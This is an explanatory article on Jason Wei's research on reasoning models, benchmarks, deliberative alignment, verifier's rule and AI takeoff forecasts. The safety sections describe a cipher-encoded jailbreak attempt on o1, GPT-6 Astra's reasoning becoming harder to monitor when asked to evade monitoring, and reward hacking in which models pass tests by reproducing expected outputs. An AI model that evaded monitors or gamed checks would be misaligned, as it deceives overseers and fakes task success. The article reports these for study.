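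Accuracy on AIME improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking (test-time compute). OpenAI plotted accuracy against each kind of compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain required a larger increase in compute than the last. The benefit of more compute also depends on the task: voting added nine points to o1's AIME score but less than one to its GPQA score.

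OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Choosing its submissions at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could evidently write many correct programs that it could not tell apart from the wrong ones.

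Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes Wei's caution that strong results on AIME and GPQA don't necessarily translate into something a user notices.

Within three months, as Willison noted, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google had released similar models, and OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 96.7% on AIME. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released a version of o3 that could use tools while reasoning, and that August it made GPT-5, with built-in thinking, available to all ChatGPT users. Extended reasoning is now a normal part of leading models.

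### Deep research and BrowseComp

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, which applied the same kind of training to the web. It searches over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a report with sources. Wei worked on it, and later spent a month running ablations on design decisions he had made by instinct. He writes that this taught him what type of reinforcement learning works well, but he doesn't give details.

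BrowseComp, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether such an agent can find obscure facts. Its question writers started from an answer and combined several facts about it into a description that few other things would fit. A question might ask for a conference paper from a certain five-year period whose first author studied at one college and whose fourth author studied at another. Finding the paper could mean going through thousands of authors' biographies, and Wei says that solving a BrowseComp problem often requires browsing hundreds of websites. Checking a proposed paper takes a couple of searches, and short answers make the grading simple. A weakness of the method is that a writer who starts from one answer can't be certain that nothing else fits the description.

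Deep research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, o3 scored 49.7% and OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of results from 2025. By September 2026 the best models scored above 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 91.5% for the model, about a point above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 92.2% for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel and 93.3% for a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

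These scores measure the whole system, not just the model. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when it condensed its earlier work to save space and 78.6% when it discarded that work. AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0% with a limit of 1,500 turns per question, well above the original deep research's score, so working longer can make up for much of a smaller model's disadvantage.

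Small differences between the top scores mean little. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ran its own comparison in August 2026. Its best configuration scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. That range includes the scores Steel.dev lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### SimpleQA: facts, guesses and abstentions

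SimpleQA, from the autumn before BrowseComp, tests whether a model already knows a fact rather than whether it can find one. It also tests whether the model can tell when it doesn't know. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

Each SimpleQA question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. The question writers also saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one model got it wrong. The scores therefore understate how often a model is right about ordinary facts. This selection might also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but Anthropic's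 Claude models did poorly on the questions too.

A ChatGPT model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. The last column below shows a simpler alternative, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
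|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

The two small OpenAI models gave about the same number of correct answers, but o1-mini, which was trained to reason, left far more questions unanswered. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored clearly lower when wrong answers were penalized.

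The F-score rewards guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(N + A). One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than c/(N + A), which is half the current F-score. GPT-4o would gain by answering any question it had a better than 19% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they describe it only for guesses that are at least 50% likely to be right. They suggest subtracting p points for each wrong answer instead. With p = 9, a model needs to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero. None of the models they tested came close, so they would all have scored lower than a model that declined every question.

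The team also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When asked for a percentage, models consistently overstated their confidence. How often a model repeated an answer was a better guide to accuracy. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched the probability that it was correct. Self-consistency relies on the same link between frequency and accuracy.

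About 3% of the reference answers are probably faulty, based on a check in which a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. A larger limitation is that people rarely ask for one isolated fact, and the paper leaves open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out that testing the two separately can't show whether a model answers the same question the same way in both. In its test, models answer five questions one at a time and then all together.

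### HealthBench: grading with rubrics

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, uses rubrics to grade responses to health conversations, because medical advice seldom has a single short answer. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good response to each conversation should include or avoid, and a language model checks the response against each criterion. This allows open-ended answers, but the result depends on the physicians' choice of criteria and on the grading model's judgment.

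A later version, HealthBench Professional, is far from saturated. OpenAI reports 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It adjusts the scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 did the grading, at least for the Claude models, so a lead of two or three points could partly reflect preferences the grader shares with the model it is grading.

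### What makes a benchmark successful

Before SimpleQA, Wei gave advice on benchmark design in a blog post, "Successful language model evals". He counts an eval as successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. By that standard, he called his two earlier evals, MGSM and BIG-Bench Hard, "decent but not among the best".

Wei recommends that an eval have at least 1,000 examples, because scores on smaller ones fluctuate too much to be useful during training. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points with 100 questions to 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.8 with SimpleQA's 4,326. He also wants one headline number, and says HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, has seen limited use because it has too many metrics. In his view, an eval should also test a task that matters, be easy to run, and be hard enough that scores don't reach the ceiling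 too soon.

Above all, a benchmark's grading has to be correct. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, an older factual benchmark, when GPT-4 became so accurate that a mismatch with the answer key was more likely to be an error in the key than in the model's answer. SimpleQA would have the same problem as scores approached 97%.

SimpleQA follows most of this advice. It is large, quick to run and accurately graded. The team read 300 responses by hand and disagreed with the automatic grader on two. Its main score is weaker because it combines knowledge and caution in a way that encourages models to guess.

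BrowseComp breaks one of Wei's rules because it is neither cheap nor simple to reproduce. Some developers allow up to ten million tokens per run, and results depend on the search tools. Companies still report it, probably because finding things online is so obviously useful. Scores rose from about 50% to over 90% in a year and a half, leaving little room for improvement. HealthBench has a meaningful task and more room for scores to improve, but its grading is harder to trust than a comparison with a known answer.

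Wei defines a benchmark's success mostly by its adoption. He advises benchmark makers to offer to run the eval on other people's models and to win over managers, which helps an eval spread whether or not it measures the right thing. He describes evals as the objective function for AI researchers, so a flaw in a popular benchmark will misdirect a lot of their work.

### Safety research

Wei has said little in public about AI safety. *Thoughts*, an index of his short posts, has only one title that mentions the subject, "Value of safety research", from 2024. He also raised it in passing in the 2024 lecture, where he illustrated why someone might let a model think for weeks or months by imagining a request for the code, documentation and research paper for the best way to make AI safe. In this example, safety is a problem AI might help to solve, but Wei doesn't estimate the danger.

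He was also one of fifteen authors of a December 2024 paper on training reasoning models to follow safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method. Earlier approaches used written rules to label good and bad responses, then trained the model on the labels, so it had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules in four steps:

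1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects responses whose chains of thought refer to those rules. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor responses.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and finetunes the model on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
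4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the second model again providing the reward.

In one example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes it in its chain of thought, recognises the trick, recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refuses.

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests too, but o1 got better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The September 2024 announcement describes the same approach without naming it and compares o1-preview with GPT-4o. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. On XSTest, which uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, o1-preview complied 97.6% of the time and GPT-4o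 92.4%. However, GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning the rules from the effect of reasoning before answering.

The tests mostly concern which requests a model should refuse, and provide much less evidence about whether an agent will overstep its instructions during a long task. The method also starts from a capable model with no safety training and relies on later steps to correct it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model.

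Deliberative alignment is in some tension with OpenAI's plan to monitor chains of thought. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, and that the company therefore could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. But the finetuning step in deliberative alignment trains the model on chains of thought that cite policy. A model that has learned to write the approved reasoning may be safer, but its reasoning is weaker evidence of what it would otherwise have done.

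Monitoring has since become harder for other reasons. When OpenAI explicitly asked GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, where it still needs its chain of thought to reach the answer.

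## Verification and the case for a gradual takeoff (2025–2026)

Reinforcement learning works only if something can judge a model's attempts. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) turned this requirement into a general claim about which tasks AI will master. Wei also argued that AI improves at a different rate on each task, and that self-improving AI would therefore take off gradually.

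### Checking and solving

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. Wei calls this gap asymmetry of verification. Building the software behind Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. BrowseComp's questions are also designed to be much easier to check than to solve.

For other tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people.

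Preparation can make answers easier to check. With an answer key, a marker can check a competition maths answer immediately, and with thorough test cases, nobody has to read a program line by line. Someone has to prepare the key or test suite first, but it can then be used to check millions of attempts. Answer keys exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, so an open problem needs a way to recognise a good answer that nobody has seen before.

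### Verifier's rule

Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI to solve a task is "proportional" to how easily solutions can be checked. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Easy checking helps because anyone who can check solutions automatically can use the results as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions. Here they are applied to two of his examples, fitting 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon and finding out whether a new diet is healthy:

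| Condition | Packing hexagons | Testing a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, smaller is better | Partly, since people value different health outcomes |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Yes, a program looks for overlaps | No, it takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | No, each diet needs its own participants |
| Low noise: the result closely tracks quality | Yes, the measurement is exact | No, people stray from diets and differ in other ways |
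| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by side length | Partly, by measures such as blood pressure |

The hexagon problem comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions, scores them automatically and feeds the best back to the model. Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check. It can focus on one problem because a solution to a valuable open problem doesn't have to generalise to others. He expects that "in the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

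Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, since each answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies that the average over many questions is still a graded score. That works if the model can answer some of the questions, but it doesn't help with a single open problem, where every failed attempt scores zero.

A later version of the essay replaces "law" with "rule" and adds a comparison with P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Wei points out that verifier's rule sets no limit on how long solving takes. The rule also covers physical problems, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction, if people build ways to measure the results quickly and at scale.

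### Weaknesses of the rule

The word "proportional" suggests more precision than the rule has, because Wei gives no units for ease of training or verifiability and no weights for the five conditions. The rule is enough to rank a hexagon problem above a diet, but not to rank two tasks that each fail a different condition.

The rule is hard to disprove with a counterexample because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve." For example, a computer can instantly check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but nobody knows an efficient way for a conventional computer to find them. If AI never finds an efficient method, a defender of the rule can say that the task was impossible. The forecast for the next few years is easier to test, though it has the same qualification.

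Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also writes that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have long records of progress on easily checked tasks but poor records for other tasks, which makes the comparison lopsided. In his earlier post on evals, Wei wrote that language models got good at summarization and translation faster than anyone could develop good evals for those tasks. Models evidently learned some hard-to-score tasks through next-word prediction without a task-specific check, so the rule fits reinforcement learning better than AI training as a whole.

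The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that verification is not easier than generation in general. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Critics reply that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof along with it. That is a good answer when the customer can be selective and nobody is trying to deceive them.

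Wentworth's argument is stronger where someone may be hiding a flaw. A reviewer can easily confirm a security hole that somebody points out, but confirming that a program has none means ruling out every possible attack. A layperson can see that Instagram loads photos but can't see whether it keeps private messages private. Wei accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do, so Wentworth's point matters more for tasks that look easy to verify because the check covers only the visible part.

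### Reward hacking

A model can exploit an incomplete check. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a programming problem. One solves it properly, three only reproduce the tests' expected outputs, and the rest fail. All four passing attempts get the same reward, so three quarters of the reward goes to cheating. With more training, the model may learn to cheat more reliably than it learns to program.

Beren (2026) likewise argues in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* that a verifier can't distinguish an honest solution from one the model took from somebody else's answer key. Developers can add a learned reward model or a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and these catch much of the obvious cheating. But the model then trains against all of these checks together, and any cheating they miss still earns reward.

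Wei knew about this problem. The idea of his 2025 post "Unstoppable RL optimization vs unhackable RL environment" is that impressive results come from applying powerful optimization in an environment the model can't cheat. The low-noise condition in verifier's rule covers part of this, but a score can track quality closely on ordinary answers and stop tracking it once a model searches for exceptions. How verifiable a task is therefore depends partly on how good the model is at finding flaws in the check, and a test suite may need to be replaced when a more capable model arrives.

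### Tasks without one right answer

Rubrics like HealthBench's extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key. The reward can be the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 4 for a wrong dose. A response that advises emergency care but gets the dose wrong and doesn't ask about other symptoms would earn (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

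This makes grading fast, scalable and continuous, which meets three of Wei's conditions. Objective truth and low noise are harder to achieve, and a model can learn to meet the criteria without giving better advice. Another approach is to train a critic model to find the statement most likely to be wrong, so the checker only has to examine that one. This relies on a specific error being easier to confirm than the absence of errors.

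### Cheap intelligence and uneven progress

Wei presented verifier's rule as part of a broader account of AI progress in a talk to the Stanford AI Club in autumn 2025. According to a written summary, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, he said that intelligence is becoming a commodity because the cost of doing something falls rapidly once AI can do it. Matching test-time compute to the question helps lower that cost, and agents have cut the time needed to find an obscure public fact from hours to minutes or seconds. Wei expects fields that depend on specialist knowledge, such as programming, to open up to more people, and private information to become relatively more valuable.

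The price of each task can fall without lowering the total bill, because cheaper intelligence has made it worthwhile to use far more of it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

Wei also argued that AI has a "jagged edge", meaning that its ability varies widely across tasks. Another summary, *AI in 2025*, gives his example of ChatGPT, which for a long time kept giving the answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. He expects faster progress on digital tasks than physical ones, on tasks that people find easy, and on tasks with plenty of data. A single clear metric can make up for missing data, because the model can then generate its own. He expects slow progress on plumbing, hairdressing and languages with few written sources.

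These rules of thumb can conflict. Most people would find it easier to learn basic plumbing than competition maths, but AI mastered the maths first, so whether a task is digital and checkable seems to matter more than whether humans find it easy. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, also expects the unevenness to last, and argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that people should plan for AI that remains extremely good at some things and poor at others.

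### Why Wei expected a gradual takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI systems that can improve themselves would rapidly surpass people at almost everything. Wei rejected this scenario in a mid-2025 post on X, predicting that self-improvement would be "extremely gradual across many years, probably a decade".

Part of his argument was that self-improvement is a matter of degree. A model's first attempts to train its successor would probably use time and compute less efficiently than human researchers do, and it would overtake them only after many trials. Its abilities would also improve at different rates. It might fix problems with style and simple factual errors first, then get better at maths and coding, while improving at Tlingit, a Native American language with a few hundred speakers, would still require somebody to collect more data.

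Wei also argued that experiments limit scientific progress more than intelligence does. AI research, for example, rewards people who run a lot of experiments rather than those who have read the most. A very capable AI might design experiments two or even five times better than the best people's, but it would still have to wait for the results. Wei called this an acceleration rather than a fast takeoff, though if research actually went five times as fast, a decade of progress would take two years.

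*AI in 2025* attributes a much nearer forecast to the Stanford talk, that AI research could be automated by 2027. The other summary gives no date. The two forecasts are compatible only if automated research would still make slow progress for years, which depends mostly on the argument about experiments.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that computers can check. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing.

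These results support Wei's forecast that AI would soon solve problems that are solvable and checkable. They go somewhat beyond it, because a proof checker gives no partial credit for a nearly correct proof, although proving intermediate results can show progress. They provide little evidence about proportionality, because testing it would require a comparison with equally difficult tasks that are hard to check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

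The broadest evidence on pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

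The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The analysis couldn't test for one bias, stronger human testers on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

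METR's trend has no sudden break, but it isn't slow, and Wei's forecast of a decade requires progress to be both smooth and slow. However, the trend mostly covers software tasks that a program can score, where verifier's rule predicts the fastest progress.

METR also tested tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Wei predicted this pattern, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models are therefore also improving at tasks that are hard to score, though a judgment by METR's own staff gives only a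 rough idea of how fast.

OpenAI's internal results fit jaggedness better than verifier's rule. Its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, examines where its research agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. Code is one of Wei's standard examples of checkable work, so something other than verifiability, perhaps task difficulty, must explain much of that gap.

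The best current case for a faster takeoff comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets it out using METR's assessment of the company. Since October 2025, capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people, less than a year away.

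Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is also measured on ECI, an index that combines benchmark scores, so it probably reflects checkable tasks more than judgment.

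Even if the doubling is real, part of Wei's argument about experiments still holds. Suppose experiments take up a share s of research time and AI can't shorten them. Research as a whole then can't go more than 1/s times as fast, however much AI speeds up everything else. If AI caused the entire doubling, s can be at most one half. If s is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3 times. AI can raise that limit by choosing better experiments, as Wei allowed, but it can't remove the limit unless it needs hardly any experiments.

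Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, that labour makes research more effective, and the research produces better models. After reading the METR report, Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger, and full automation of AI research closer, than he had believed. For the second stage, he thinks the report rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already prevent a doubling, but not the possibility that a shortage will limit progress later. He is therefore more confident about how soon AI research will be automated than about whether an explosion in capability will follow.

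OpenAI's plans also cast doubt on Wei's dates. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Progress from intern to researcher would fit the partial, staged automation Wei described, but the whole sequence would finish less than three years after his post. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the hardest stage may remain.

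### From Meta to Mercor

Wei left OpenAI for Meta's new superintelligence lab in July 2025, the month he published the verification essay. On 18 November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that Wei was joining the company as chief scientist. Sina Tech's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026) reports that Wei had been a Mercor customer and will help build its research team, with a focus on data and evals.

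Mercor began as a recruitment company in 2023 and now pays specialists to write tasks, judge models' answers and produce training data. It claims a network of more than five million experts, and investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026. Its APEX benchmarks cover work in consulting, investment banking, law, accounting and software engineering. Mercor reports that further training raised the open model Qwen3.5-397B's first-attempt success rate on APEX-Agents from 16% to 27%.

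The same material can be used to both test and train models. In a 2026 talk published by the conference series AI Engineer, a speaker said that RL environments and evals are "really the same thing", because both consist of tasks, the software around the model and a way of scoring. Much of Mercor's business is thus making professional work checkable enough for reinforcement learning. Verifier's rule implies that this is the way to automate such work. Wei said he made the move because more companies are starting to train AI models and data will shape the next frontier.
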